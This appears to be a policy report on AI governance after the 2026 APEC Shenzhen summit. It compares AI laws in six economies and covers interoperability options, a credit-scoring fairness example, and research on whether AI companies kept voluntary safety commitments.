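The *2026 APEC Leaders' Shenzhen Outlook* (2026), in the English text from the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone, has 23 paragraphs. Most of what the leaders agreed on technology is in the three paragraphs under the heading "Innovation", which almost always use the term "digital and emerging technologies" where the business leaders had written "AI".

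The leaders support "human-centric innovation, responsible approaches" and the adoption of these technologies in every part of the economy. The English version is unclear about what the approaches apply to. The Chinese version published by Xinhua is clearer: the leaders support a responsible way of promoting the technologies' use. In that reading, responsibility falls mainly on the hospital or factory that adopts a system, as it did in the digital ministers' statement from Chengdu.

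The leaders encourage members to address the risks of leaked or stolen data, internet fraud and deliberate misuse of these technologies to do harm. The list is nearly the same as the one ministers drew up in July, and it also omits unintended harm. For example, it would cover bank customers' losses to scams, but not a payment that the bank's own AI agent sent to the wrong account.

The leaders also chose firmer wording for growth than for risks. They "will continue to invest" in infrastructure for these technologies and will make more use of data, but they only "encourage" members to address the risks. Neither wording is binding, though officials negotiate such verbs with care.

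Only one sentence in the Innovation section deals with how companies develop AI. In it, the leaders recognise the importance of respecting intellectual property, which could matter to writers, film studios and software firms whose work AI developers use for training. The business request for an AI governance framework did not cover intellectual property.

The rest of the Outlook adds little on AI. In the full Chinese text, the leaders want reliable and affordable energy for digital and emerging technologies, and want those technologies to improve energy systems and farming. AI also appears in the name of a ministers' meeting. The leaders do not call anywhere in the text for a framework for governing AI or ask officials to start writing one, although they welcome a framework on trade digitalisation that runs from 2027 to 2030.

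Two passages could nevertheless help companies that want compatible AI rules. In the section on connectivity, the leaders promise to strengthen cooperation on "standards and conformity assessment procedures". Conformity assessment means checking that a product meets a standard, and governments need to trust one another's checks before they can accept the results. The passage covers products in general, so members could apply it to AI. The leaders also promise to keep working on the flow of data "across borders", a phrase that the ministers had left out in July and that ABAC had asked for in April.

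The table compares the main parts of the business request with the two texts.

| Business request on AI | Shenzhen Outlook | APEC technology statement |
|---|---|---|
| Governance framework | absent | absent |
| Responsible | "responsible approaches" | absent |
| Safe | "secure", of the innovation ecosystem | only safety at work |
| Controllable | absent | absent |
| Interoperable | absent; cooperation on standards in general | absent |
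| Encouraging innovation | "innovation-driven approaches" | "innovation-driven" |
| For everyone's benefit | "for the benefit of all our peoples" | "prosperity for all" |
| Help for small firms | "accessible digital tools" | faster digital transformation |
| "AI Plus" | label absent; adoption in all sectors | label absent; adoption across sectors |

The leaders adopted the aims that no member is likely to oppose, such as innovation and help for small firms. They did not adopt the framework or the two most distinctive words in the business summit's call, "controllable" and "interoperable".

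On other subjects, the leaders did more of what the Shenzhen Initiative had requested. They endorsed a new Connectivity Blueprint, encouraged the use of the APEC Business Travel Card and promised more paperless trade. This is weak evidence that the Initiative persuaded anyone, because the Initiative came out so late. Near the end of the Outlook, the leaders call business an important partner and look forward to working more with ABAC and the APEC observer PECC. They mention neither the CEO Summit nor its Initiative.

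### A statement about jobs

The *APEC Statement on Harnessing Digital and Emerging Technologies for Employment and Prosperity* (2026) has six paragraphs in the English version from the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone. The leaders aim to use technology to create good jobs, improve working conditions and help small firms modernise. They want more digital skills training, including vocational courses, for people whose work is changing. They also promise, in a seven-word sentence, to "protect the rights of workers".

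Businesses had asked for much of this, especially the training. A worker in a Peruvian packing plant might gain more from a good course on new machinery than from principles on AI governance.

The leaders also encourage public and private employment services to use digital and emerging technologies to match workers with jobs, "where appropriate". Job matching is among the uses of AI that can most harm individuals. A system that learns from past hiring may rank women or older people lower because employers hired fewer of them in the past, and applicants may never learn why they weren't interviewed. The statement includes no safeguard against this, such as a right to an explanation or human review.

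The leaders' text has just as little about risk in general. "Safety" appears only in "occupational safety and health", and "responsible" only where the leaders name the group that will be responsible for the work. The text does not mention misuse, security or trust. Chen's consensus on safe deployment and responsible application appears only in the Outlook, in a few phrases.

### What became of China's proposal

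The adopted statement could be a retitled and reworded version of China's proposed AI statement. Like the draft that APEC described, the final text covers health care, education, energy and wider access to technology, but it does not include the draft's call for safe and trusted AI.

The phrase "digital and emerging technologies" occurs 14 times in the body of the statement, sometimes where it hardly fits. The leaders refer to "digital and emerging technologies literacy" and "digital and emerging technologies products and services", where "AI literacy" and "AI products and services" would be ordinary English. This is another hint that an earlier draft may well have used "AI" and that somebody may have replaced it throughout.

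At least one such change is visible in the Outlook. In July the ministers wrote of "the deliberate misuse of AI", but the leaders' English text has "digital and emerging technologies" instead. The Chinese version that Xinhua published and distributed to other outlets still refers to the misuse of "AI and other emerging technologies". It also omits "digital" from the title of the technology statement. The Chinese translators may have worked partly from an older draft or reused the wording from Chengdu.

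None of this proves that the adopted statement began as the Chinese proposal. Health care and education appear in many APEC texts on technology. China had also proposed outcomes on both AI and the digital economy, and officials could have merged two drafts, which would explain a broader term. The focus on employment is also unexplained, because EconoTimes' summary of the proposal does not mention jobs.

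It is also unclear who wanted the change, if there was one. A member might have objected to a statement about AI alone, or China might have offered the broader wording to get a text that everybody could accept. China also got something other than what it had proposed in August on the free trade area. The Outlook endorses no standalone document on that subject and refers only to continuing work on the agenda. Any of the 21 members could have objected to the AI statement, so the known views of the United States on AI rules are not enough to identify it as the one that did.

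### Why Washington rejects global AI governance

The American position was well known before the Shenzhen meetings. At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off, and the United States declined to sign the summit's declaration. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". He repeated this at the next AI summit, in New Delhi in February 2026.

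One reason is that international rules take years to negotiate, and the administration believes that the officials who write them will slow companies down and deny people the benefits of AI. Another is sovereignty, because voters can remove a government that regulates AI badly but not an international body that does. American officials also distrust some of those they would be working with. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 said that too many international efforts promoted burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct, or reflected attempts by Chinese companies to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

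Donald Trump took a similar position on 19 November, the day the APEC leaders adopted their documents. According to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". The remark concerns regulation in general, so it doesn't show what American negotiators had said about China's draft or whether they had seen the business leaders' request, made the day before.

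The United States accepted the APEC AI Initiative (2026–2030), endorsed the voluntary New Delhi declaration, and leads an APEC project of dialogues between officials and companies. All three leave each government free to decide its own rules. The Shenzhen request could have been acceptable on the same grounds, because interoperable rules stay national and APEC has no central authority that could control anything. A single regional framework with "controllable" among its principles would be harder to reconcile with the American position, and the Initiative's wording also allows for such a framework.

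The administration objects to outside control, but it already accepts AI rules that reach across borders when the United States alone writes them. Its rule of 16 November affects data centres outside the country. A company that runs American chips in Malaysia, for example, may have to turn away a Chinese customer because of the rule. There may be good security reasons for this.

### The case for common rules

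AI systems cross borders more easily than regulators do. If a fault in an American AI agent empties bank accounts in Peru, the Peruvian authorities can question the bank, but they can't inspect the model. They may also not hear that another country found the same fault a month earlier. Even good national laws can't solve this problem alone, because the harm occurs in one country and the information about the fault is in another.

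Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, made a general version of this argument in Shenzhen. Xinhua reported him as saying that no economy could manage the current wave of technological change alone, and that members needed to work together to develop and use AI and face its risks. Xinhua had reason to choose quotations that suited the host. But Australia is a close American ally and was not among the first signatories of WAICO, China's new AI organisation, so the wish for cooperation extends beyond China's partners.

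Common rules also don't require central control. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, which the United States helped to write, the American regulator, rather than a world authority, certifies American aircraft. Other members recognise its certificates as long as its requirements meet an agreed minimum. American voters therefore keep their own regulator, while American manufacturers can sell the same aircraft in many countries. A similar arrangement for AI would answer the sovereignty objection and much of the cost objection.

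It would also partly answer the worry about China. The United States can veto a bad text in APEC but has no seat in WAICO. If it keeps AI rules out of APEC, smaller members that want help with those rules may turn to WAICO in Shanghai.

The comparison with aviation is weakest on testing. Regulators could agree on minimum requirements for planes because engineers knew a good deal about why aircraft crashed. There is no such agreement on how to show that an AI system is safe, and a test can become outdated within months as the systems improve. If governments wrote a poor test into an international standard, companies might spend years passing it without making anyone safer. The American concern about speed is therefore a good argument against detailed common standards now, but a much weaker one against telling other governments about serious faults, which does not require agreement on what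 a safe system is.

### Judging the summit

Xinhua, China's state news agency, counted 75 outcomes in its review of the week and called them a new milestone for APEC. China held 321 APEC meetings and events during its year as host, a record for the forum. These figures measure effort fairly well, but a count of outcomes treats a new blueprint the same as a sentence that "encourages" something.

Gurjit Singh, a retired Indian ambassador, was more reserved. In *Shenzhen APEC*, a newspaper column published two weeks later, Singh (2026) put the number of outcomes at 50 and thought it creditable that all 21 economies had taken part and adopted a common document. But Singh judged that China had hosted well "without emerging as APEC's undisputed visionary leader". India is not a member of APEC, which gave Singh some distance from the event, but it is a rival of China, so an Indian writer might also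 be reluctant to credit China with leadership.

Singh added that a meeting between Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin had partly overshadowed the summit. The three presidents issued a four-point declaration on UN reform, stable petroleum supplies, the immunity of officials and the principle that nuclear war must never be fought. None of the points concerned AI, although the meeting gave the leaders of the two countries with the most advanced AI companies a rare chance to make a joint statement on it.

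### Who will carry out the statement

The technology statement, unlike the Shenzhen Initiative, names the groups responsible for carrying it out. The leaders gave the main responsibility to APEC's Human Resources Development Working Group, made up of officials who deal with education, training and labour. Other APEC groups are to help within their own mandates, and ABAC and PECC are to work closely with them "as appropriate". ABAC therefore has a formal role in the work, unlike the CEO Summit, and its plan to help small firms use AI in 2027 would fit the statement well.

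The senior officials' annual report on economic and technical cooperation will cover progress. The leaders set no targets, so the report could list training courses without showing whether they helped anyone find a better job. It would be more useful if members also counted how many trainees were still in work a year later.

No APEC group was instructed in Shenzhen to draft an AI governance framework of the kind the business summit requested. The working group's members know about apprenticeships and labour markets and would not be expected to compare safety tests for AI models. APEC's two digital groups are closer to that subject, but their task is to review the APEC AI Initiative (2026–2030), which contains no common rules.

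The Aotearoa Plan of Action may offer a more promising opening. ABAC had wanted governments to add joint work on AI to the plan, and APEC reported in August that the plan's five-year review was considering how members' collective actions could better address AI. According to the Outlook, foreign and trade ministers have since approved the review. Vietnam will host APEC in 2027, and its leader, To Lam, promised in Shenzhen to carry out the results of China's year. As host, Vietnam will name the next chair of the senior officials, who could put the business leaders' request on the agenda early enough for officials to negotiate it.

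## How AI laws differ across APEC and what would make them interoperable

Vietnam, which hosts APEC in 2027, has one of the region's most demanding AI laws. Singapore has no general AI law, and the United States has none at the federal level. If officials take up the business leaders' request for interoperable rules, they will have to connect regulatory systems that differ in whom they bind, what they require and what happens to companies that don't comply.

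### The rules in six economies

The table gives the main rules in force in late 2026.

| Economy | Main instrument | Whom it binds | Main duties | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, 22 January 2026 | Companies that develop AI or use it in their products and services | Tell users about AI; manage the risks of high-impact uses and very large models | Up to 30 million won (about $20,000), suspended for now |
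| Vietnam | Law on Artificial Intelligence, 1 March 2026 | Developers, providers, deployers and users | Classify systems by risk; assess high-risk ones before use; report serious incidents | Administrative or criminal; the government sets the fines |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act, fully in force 1 September 2025 | Mostly the government itself | Companies cooperate with government policy | None |
| China | Interim Measures on generative AI, 15 August 2023; labelling rules, 1 September 2025 | Companies offering generative AI to the public in mainland China | Keep out banned content; label output; some file algorithms and pass a security assessment | Warnings, suspension, and fines under data and cybersecurity laws |
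| Singapore | Model AI Governance Framework, 2019, with later additions; Personal Data Protection Act, 2012 | The framework binds nobody; the Act binds private organisations that handle personal data | Voluntary good practice; lawful use of data | For data breaches of the Act, up to S$1 million or 10 percent of local turnover |
| United States | No general federal law; voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, January 2023 | Nobody | Voluntary risk management | Only under older laws |

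South Korea's AI Basic Act covers high-impact AI, high-performance AI and generative AI (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*). High-impact AI includes systems for hiring and loan screening. Companies that offer them must manage the risks, explain results as far as the technology allows and keep a person in charge. The safety duties for high-performance AI apply to models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The Act also applies to companies abroad, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). But Park (2026) reported that the government had deferred fines for one year.

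Vietnam's law is the most detailed of the six. The government's English translation, VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), distinguishes the developer, who builds or trains a system, from the provider, who offers it under its own name, and the deployer, who uses it for business. Providers classify their own systems as high, medium or low risk. A high-risk system needs a conformity assessment before anyone may use it. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* (2026), the prime minister's list of high-risk systems took effect on 15 August 2026, and 31 of its 46 entries concern transport. Systems not on the list are exempt from the heaviest duties.

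Japan took nearly the opposite approach. Under the AI Promotion Act, the government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and advise the companies involved, but it can't fine them. Japanese laws on privacy, copyright and product liability still apply to AI.

China regulates one technology at a time and began with recommendation algorithms in 2022. Its measures on generative AI apply to services for the public, so they do not cover tools that a company uses only internally. Singapore relies on guidance and on AI Verify, a set of testing tools that the government released in 2022. Binding duties come from its privacy law and from sector regulators, especially the Monetary Authority of Singapore, which supervises banks.

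In the United States, federal agencies apply older laws on credit, discrimination and consumer protection to AI. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most powerful models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York has passed a similar law. In early December, Congress was considering several proposals for federal rules but had passed none.

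Fines are a poor guide to how strict these rules are. Vietnam can keep a high-risk system off the market until its provider completes an assessment, and a few months' delay would probably cost a company more than South Korea's maximum fine. The six economies also regulate different things. China mainly regulates what AI tells the public, while South Korea and Vietnam focus more on what people use it for. A Vietnamese conformity certificate would not help a company comply with Japan's Act, because the Act has no matching requirement.

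### Four ways to connect different rules

The ways of making different rules interoperable vary mostly in how far one government has to rely on another.

A shared technical standard gives companies in different countries the same procedure to follow. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets out how an organisation should assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, keep records and correct mistakes. It applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI, according to CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*, the draft for adopting it as a European standard. An outside auditor can certify that a company follows the standard. The company can then show the certificate abroad, but foreign customers and regulators have to trust the auditor and the body that accredits auditors. In January 2026 the technology group FPT became the first company from Vietnam, an APEC member, to obtain the certificate,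 according to BriefGlance's *Vietnam's FPT Sets AI Governance Standard with Global Certification* (2026). The certificate covers how a company manages its AI and does not guarantee that its models are accurate.

A published mapping, or crosswalk, shows which parts of two frameworks correspond. In October 2023 Singapore and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published one that links AI Verify to the American risk framework, and the institute produced another with Japan in 2024. A company that has documented its work for Singapore can look up which American recommendations it has already met. Mappings are easy for governments to agree on because they exchange only information and no regulator gives up a decision. But the company has to trust that the officials compared the texts correctly, and sections with matching headings can have different requirements. For example, two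 frameworks may each have a chapter on fairness but measure it differently.

Mutual recognition requires more of governments, because a regulator that accepts test results or certificates from a laboratory it doesn't supervise has to trust both the laboratory and the foreign authority that oversees it. APEC's members agreed on such an arrangement for telecommunications equipment in 1998, and they can join it in two stages. In the first, they accept one another's test reports but still decide for themselves whether to approve a product. In the second, they also accept one another's approvals. Singapore and South Korea agreed to recognise each other's cybersecurity labels for smart devices from January 2025.

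AI still lacks much of what made this possible for telephones. Vietnam's law encourages the recognition of assessment results across borders but doesn't require officials to accept them. According to VCI Legal's *Vietnam's New AI Decree 142* (2026), it was unclear in May 2026 which organisations were licensed to assess AI systems even inside Vietnam.

Governments can also make legal commitments to each other on AI in trade agreements. Each then has to trust the others to keep their commitments or be ready to start a dispute. As of January 2025, 14 Asia-Pacific trade agreements mentioned AI and nine had provisions specifically about it, according to Global Issues' *Shaping AI Rules Through Trade Agreements* (2025).

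The best-known example is the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA), which Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed in 2020 and South Korea joined in 2024. Its members "shall endeavour" to promote frameworks for the trusted, safe and responsible use of AI. The phrase has since spread, and Law Insider's *Common use of Artificial Intelligence Clause in Contracts* reproduces it as a standard clause. The wording only requires a government to try, so if it tries and fails, another member would have little basis for taking it to arbitration.

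Article 12.5 of the *Text of the DEPA*, published by Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry, allows cooperation to include "mutual recognition, equivalence or harmonisation", with the details in separate memoranda. The treaty's members could therefore agree to accept one another's AI tests without negotiating a new treaty.

Vietnam is not a member of DEPA, but it and Singapore both belong to the CPTPP, a larger trade pact around the Pacific. PECC (2025) proposed adding AI principles to the CPTPP's electronic commerce rules, including standards for transparent algorithms and for regulation in proportion to risk. That would cover Vietnam but not South Korea, which has not joined the pact.

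### What happened when APEC tried this with privacy

APEC's leaders endorsed the Cross-Border Privacy Rules (CBPR) in 2011. The rules were meant to let a company prove in one economy that it protects personal data and have the proof count in others, even though their privacy laws differ. The company applies to an approved private assessor, which checks the company's practices against a common list of requirements. If the company passes and later breaks the rules, a privacy regulator can take action. CIPL's *Global CBPR & Global PRP Systems Playbook* (2026), a guide from a think tank whose members include many large companies, calls the system "streamlined, yet flexible".

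In 2022 seven APEC members announced the Global CBPR Forum, a body outside APEC. The forum aims to help "bridge different regulatory approaches to data protection and privacy", according to its founding declaration on the U.S. Department of Commerce website. When its global certificates became available in June 2025, the forum had nine full members, according to Inside Privacy's *Global CBPR and PRP Certifications Launched*: Australia, Canada, Japan, Mexico, the Philippines, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States. All nine belong to APEC. Dubai's financial centre has since joined, but China and Vietnam have not.

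Companies have been slow to sign up. The Global CBPR Forum's *Global Forum Assembly (GFA) Chair Annual Report* (2026) reports about 100 companies at the launch, covering more than 2,000 entities, and growth of 30 percent in the first nine months. The resulting total of about 130 companies is very small for a group that includes the American and Japanese economies, some fifteen years after APEC's leaders endorsed the idea.

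The certificate's limited legal value is probably part of the reason. Japan, Singapore, Dubai's financial centre and Bermuda recognised it during the year as a lawful basis for sending personal data abroad. Where the law doesn't recognise it, a company pays for the assessment and still has to do the ordinary paperwork.

A certificate for AI could start the same way, with a few willing governments. If they worked outside APEC, they wouldn't need the consent of all 21 members and could admit economies from other regions. But the privacy system connected governments that already trusted one another fairly well. It has not yet helped connect American and Chinese rules, a harder problem that an APEC framework would have to address.

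### One credit-scoring model in three markets

Suppose a company in Singapore has built a model that predicts whether a person will repay a loan. Banks in South Korea, Vietnam and Singapore want to use it to accept or reject applicants automatically. The table lists the main documents and tests, and how much of the work the company could reuse.

| Document or test | South Korea | Vietnam | Singapore | Reusable? |
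|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the model and its data | required | required | the bank will need it | mostly |
| Risk-management plan | required | required | the bank will need it | mostly |
| Impact assessment | encouraged, on people's rights | required, on personal data | required for some uses of data | partly |
| Filing with the AI authority | optional request to confirm the model's status | required, through a national portal | none | no |
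| Conformity assessment before launch | none | required | none | the evidence only |
| Information for applicants | notice of AI, and an explanation | how the system works, and its risks | notice of how the bank uses their data | the design only |
| Accuracy and bias tests on local borrowers | needed | needed | needed | the method only |
| Local legal contact | for large foreign companies | required | already based there | no |

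Vietnam's detailed AI rules, Decree 142, accept equivalent international technical documentation, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026). They also let a company submit its assessment of personal-data risks in place of a separate risk classification file. The company could therefore use a good technical file from Singapore to meet much of Vietnam's documentation requirement, without any agreement between the two governments. Vietnam would still make its own decision about the system.

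Some of the remaining work is purely local. The Singapore company would need a legal contact in Vietnam, and a commercial presence or authorised representative there if its model requires outside certification. It would have to report urgent serious incidents within 72 hours and other serious incidents within five working days. Vietnamese banks would also have to monitor high-risk credit systems continuously, as VnExpress' *Ngân hàng phải giám sát liên tục với hệ thống AI* (2026) reported in October.

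Foreign companies need local help even to find out what the rules are. In August, Tuoi Tre News' *Vietnam considers $3,800 cap on AI-approved banking transactions* (2026) described a draft that would let AI approve transactions of up to 100 million dong. In November, the same outlet published *AI transactions exceeding $3,800 classified as high-risk in Vietnam*, but the article's summary gave the threshold as 10 million dong, or $380, a tenth of the figure in the headline.

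Paperwork helps least in predicting how the model will behave in a new market. A credit-scoring model trained on Korean card payments may misjudge a Vietnamese market trader who is paid in cash. The same score might correspond to three defaults per hundred loans in Seoul and nine in Hanoi. The Korean test report would still be accurate, but a Vietnamese bank could learn very little from it about its own customers. The company has to collect local data and test the model again.

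Fairness is even harder, because a better test can't settle it. Suppose a model screens two groups of 1,000 loan applicants each, and 100 people in group A and 200 in group B would default. In both groups, the model catches 60 percent of future defaulters, and half of the people it rejects would have defaulted. It therefore rejects 120 people in group A and 240 in group B. Those rejections include 60 of the 900 people in group A who would have repaid, or about 7 percent, and 120 of the 800 in group B, or 15 percent.

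The general rule is that the share of reliable borrowers a model rejects equals

*p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *s*,

where *p* is the group's default rate, *v* the share of rejected applicants who would have defaulted and *s* the share of defaulters the model catches. If *v* and *s* are the same for both groups but *p* differs, reliable borrowers in the group with more defaults fare worse. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova described this conflict in 2017, and only a model that never rejected a reliable borrower would escape it. To treat reliable borrowers equally, a bank must let rejections mean something different in each group or catch a smaller share of defaulters in one of them.

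Vietnam's law requires fairness and non-discrimination but gives no formula for measuring them. If Vietnamese and Korean regulators chose different measures, a company selling in both countries might need two versions of its model, even if its documents matched.

The loan officer's role in automated credit decisions also varies in ways that documents can't show. Vietnam treats these decisions as high-risk only if no credit officer independently approves them, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes the general principle as "meaningful human review". A bank could avoid the high-risk classification by having an officer approve each loan. But an officer who confirms several hundred scores a day is unlikely to correct many of them, and a regulator would have to visit the bank to see whether this was happening.

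The laws also differ on who pays for harm. Under Vietnam's law, the deployer must compensate people harmed by a high-risk system, even if everyone followed the rules, and may then seek reimbursement from the provider. In this example, the bank would pay the rejected applicant and could then bill the provider in Singapore. South Korea's AI Basic Act has no equivalent rule, so the company would need different contracts and probably different insurance in each market.

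### Would common rules sink to the weakest?

If passing the easiest test lets companies sell everywhere, governments with stricter tests lose business without protecting anyone. Critics of interoperability worry that those governments would then relax their rules.

South Korea shows how this might begin. Its suspension of fines is meant to have an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium", according to official documents quoted in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. If Vietnam accepted a Korean company's paperwork during the suspension, it would be relying on documents that the company faced no fine for getting wrong.

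A worse case occurred in Europe, where private certifiers approve many medical devices and one certifier's approval allows a device to be sold across the European market. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse secretly filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone, although the German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved its quality-management system. Hundreds of thousands of women had received the company's implants by the time French inspectors found out in 2010. TÜV Rheinland had checked the company's procedures, much as an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would, but the company hid what it was doing from the auditors.

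After the scandal, the European Union tightened its common rules. A 2017 regulation increased the supervision of certifiers and required unannounced inspections of manufacturers. No single country could have done this for the whole market. The privacy system has also become more demanding, though no scandal prompted the change. The Global CBPR Forum says certified companies will have to meet 57 requirements instead of 50 from April 2027, including new ones on reporting data breaches and assessing risks. This shows that a common test need not stay at the level of its least demanding member, although a longer list can still be easy to meet and companies that dislike it can leave the system.

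Governments can reduce the risk further by accepting foreign measurements but making approval decisions themselves, as APEC's members do in the first stage of the telecommunications arrangement. In the credit example, a laboratory in Singapore could report that the model turns away 15 percent of reliable borrowers in group B. A regulator with a 20 percent limit would approve the model, while one with a 10 percent limit would reject it. The company would pay for one test per set of borrowers, and the stricter country would keep its standard.

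This works only if regulators can judge the report. A ministry with no AI specialists may copy the decision of a bigger neighbour. The assessors also need oversight, because the companies they assess usually pay them. Vietnam's law requires assessors to be independent and has the state monitor them periodically, which is a sensible start. Interoperability is more likely to weaken protection where governments recognise certificates before they have anyone who can check the certifiers.

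### Where shared words stop helping

Some disputes would continue even if all 21 members agreed on what "safe" and "interoperable" mean, because governments want AI to do different things.

Control of political content is the clearest case. China's measures require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Vietnam prohibits using AI to spread falsified content that could seriously harm national security or public order. In the United States, the Constitution's protection of free speech makes it very hard for the government to order a company to suppress political opinions. If a chatbot refuses to discuss the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, laboratories in Beijing and Taipei could measure how often it refuses and get the same result. A Chinese regulator would want a high refusal rate, while most people in Taiwan would consider that a defect.

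Rules on data location cause a similar problem. China told the APEC leaders' meeting that it wanted efficient, convenient and secure data flows across borders, 高 reported, and hardly any member would object to that. But China requires companies to pass a government security assessment before they send important data abroad. Vietnam's AI law goes beyond data and requires certain important AI applications in essential sectors to run on national AI infrastructure. If that included credit scoring, the Singapore company would have to move its model to approved computers, whatever certificates it held. Vietnam also drafted fines of up to 80 million dong, about $3,000, for companies that don't file an impact assessment before transferring data abroad, according to MLex's *Vietnam releases draft sanctions decree under Data Law* (2025).

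DEPA has articles on moving data across borders and on the location of computing facilities, but an annex exempts both from its dispute procedure. The four member governments are on good terms, but even they did not let arbitrators rule on whether they had kept to their common position on data.

Governments can stop recognising foreign tests over national security concerns, even when the arrangement already works. The US Federal Communications Commission, which regulates communications equipment, had for years accepted tests from laboratories in China. In May 2025 it voted to stop recognising laboratories controlled by foreign adversaries, including the Chinese government. Its concern was who ran the laboratories, so more accurate measurements would not have changed the decision. AI testing would raise this concern more strongly, because a thorough tester may need access to the internals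 of a model that the tester's government would like to copy or attack.

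## Whether companies keep voluntary AI promises

In the Shenzhen Initiative, the region's businesses pledged to use AI responsibly and keep it controllable. Companies can start keeping that promise at once, while governments would need years to negotiate interoperable rules. Researchers have checked how AI companies carried out two earlier sets of similar promises, one made to the White House in 2023 and the other at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

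### What companies promised the White House

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments with President Joe Biden's administration. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists the companies' eight commitments. They promised to test their models for dangers such as help with weapons or hacking, share information about risks, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model. The other four commitments were to label AI-made sound and images, publish reports on what models can and can't do, study harms such as discrimination, and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate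 change.

Some of these promises are easy to check, such as whether a company pays outsiders for finding flaws. But the companies also promised to "commit generally to" advancing privacy and protecting children, which is too vague to check. The White House set no deadlines and assigned nobody to monitor progress.

### A score of 53 percent

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for all 16 companies, using only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each of the 480 answers separately. They agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

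The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent and Apple last with 13 percent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74 percent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 percent.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent, with eleven scoring zero. (One passage in the study gives 22.9 percent, but the individual scores fit the lower figure.) They averaged 34 percent on rewards for reporting flaws, and eight scored zero. The best result, 92 percent for labelling AI-made sound and images, is inflated because half the companies made no such models and automatically got full marks. Without those marks, the overall average would be about 50 percent. Every company reported what its models could do, but such reports also serve as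 advertising.

The study measures disclosure, so it does not show that the companies broke 47 percent of their promises. Apart from the reports on their models, the companies had not promised to publish evidence of what they did. A company that guarded its model weights well but said nothing about it, partly to avoid helping thieves, would still score zero. The scoring could also be too generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although Wang and colleagues noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

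The scores also can't show whether the promises changed anything, because the researchers had no scores from before 2023 and no similar group of companies that hadn't signed. OpenAI might have hired outside testers anyway. The Frontier Model Forum's members may have scored higher because they took the promises more seriously, or because they were large AI developers that already did much of this work. The study does show that, well over a year after most of the companies signed, outsiders often couldn't tell whether they had kept their promises. The researchers suggested an easy remedy, that companies report six months after making a promise on what they have done.

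### The promise made in Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 included a task that outsiders could check. Britain and South Korea, co-hosts of the Seoul summit, announced that 16 companies had agreed to the commitments. Thirteen of the companies were based in APEC economies, including Naver and Samsung in South Korea and Zhipu in China.

In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next AI summit, which France held in February 2025. The companies had to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and explain how they would stay below them. They promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

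Anyone can check whether a company has published a safety framework by looking on its website. An earlier promise was harder to check, and the public needed a journalist to find out whether companies had kept it. In 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, four leading developers agreed to let government testers examine their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had yet to provide this access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

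Four more companies later joined the original 16. Twelve of the 20 have published a framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models:

- **Published, among the original 16:** Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI.
- **Published, among those that joined later:** Magic and Nvidia.
- **Published something narrower:** IBM summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.
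- **Published nothing:** 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

The deadline probably helped. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) recorded that only three of the original companies had detailed policies before the Seoul summit. By March 2025, a month after the French summit, METR counted twelve. It still counted twelve in December 2025, so companies that missed the deadline seem to have felt little pressure to catch up.

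The most recent check, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers only seven of the 20 companies. According to the index, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no published framework in June 2026, almost 16 months after the deadline. Mistral has signed the European Union's code of practice for AI, which requires companies to give regulators such a framework, so regulators may have seen one that the public hasn't.

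### What the published frameworks commit companies to

A company could meet the Seoul deadline with a document that promised very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent (Cohere) to 34 percent (Anthropic), with a median of 18 percent.

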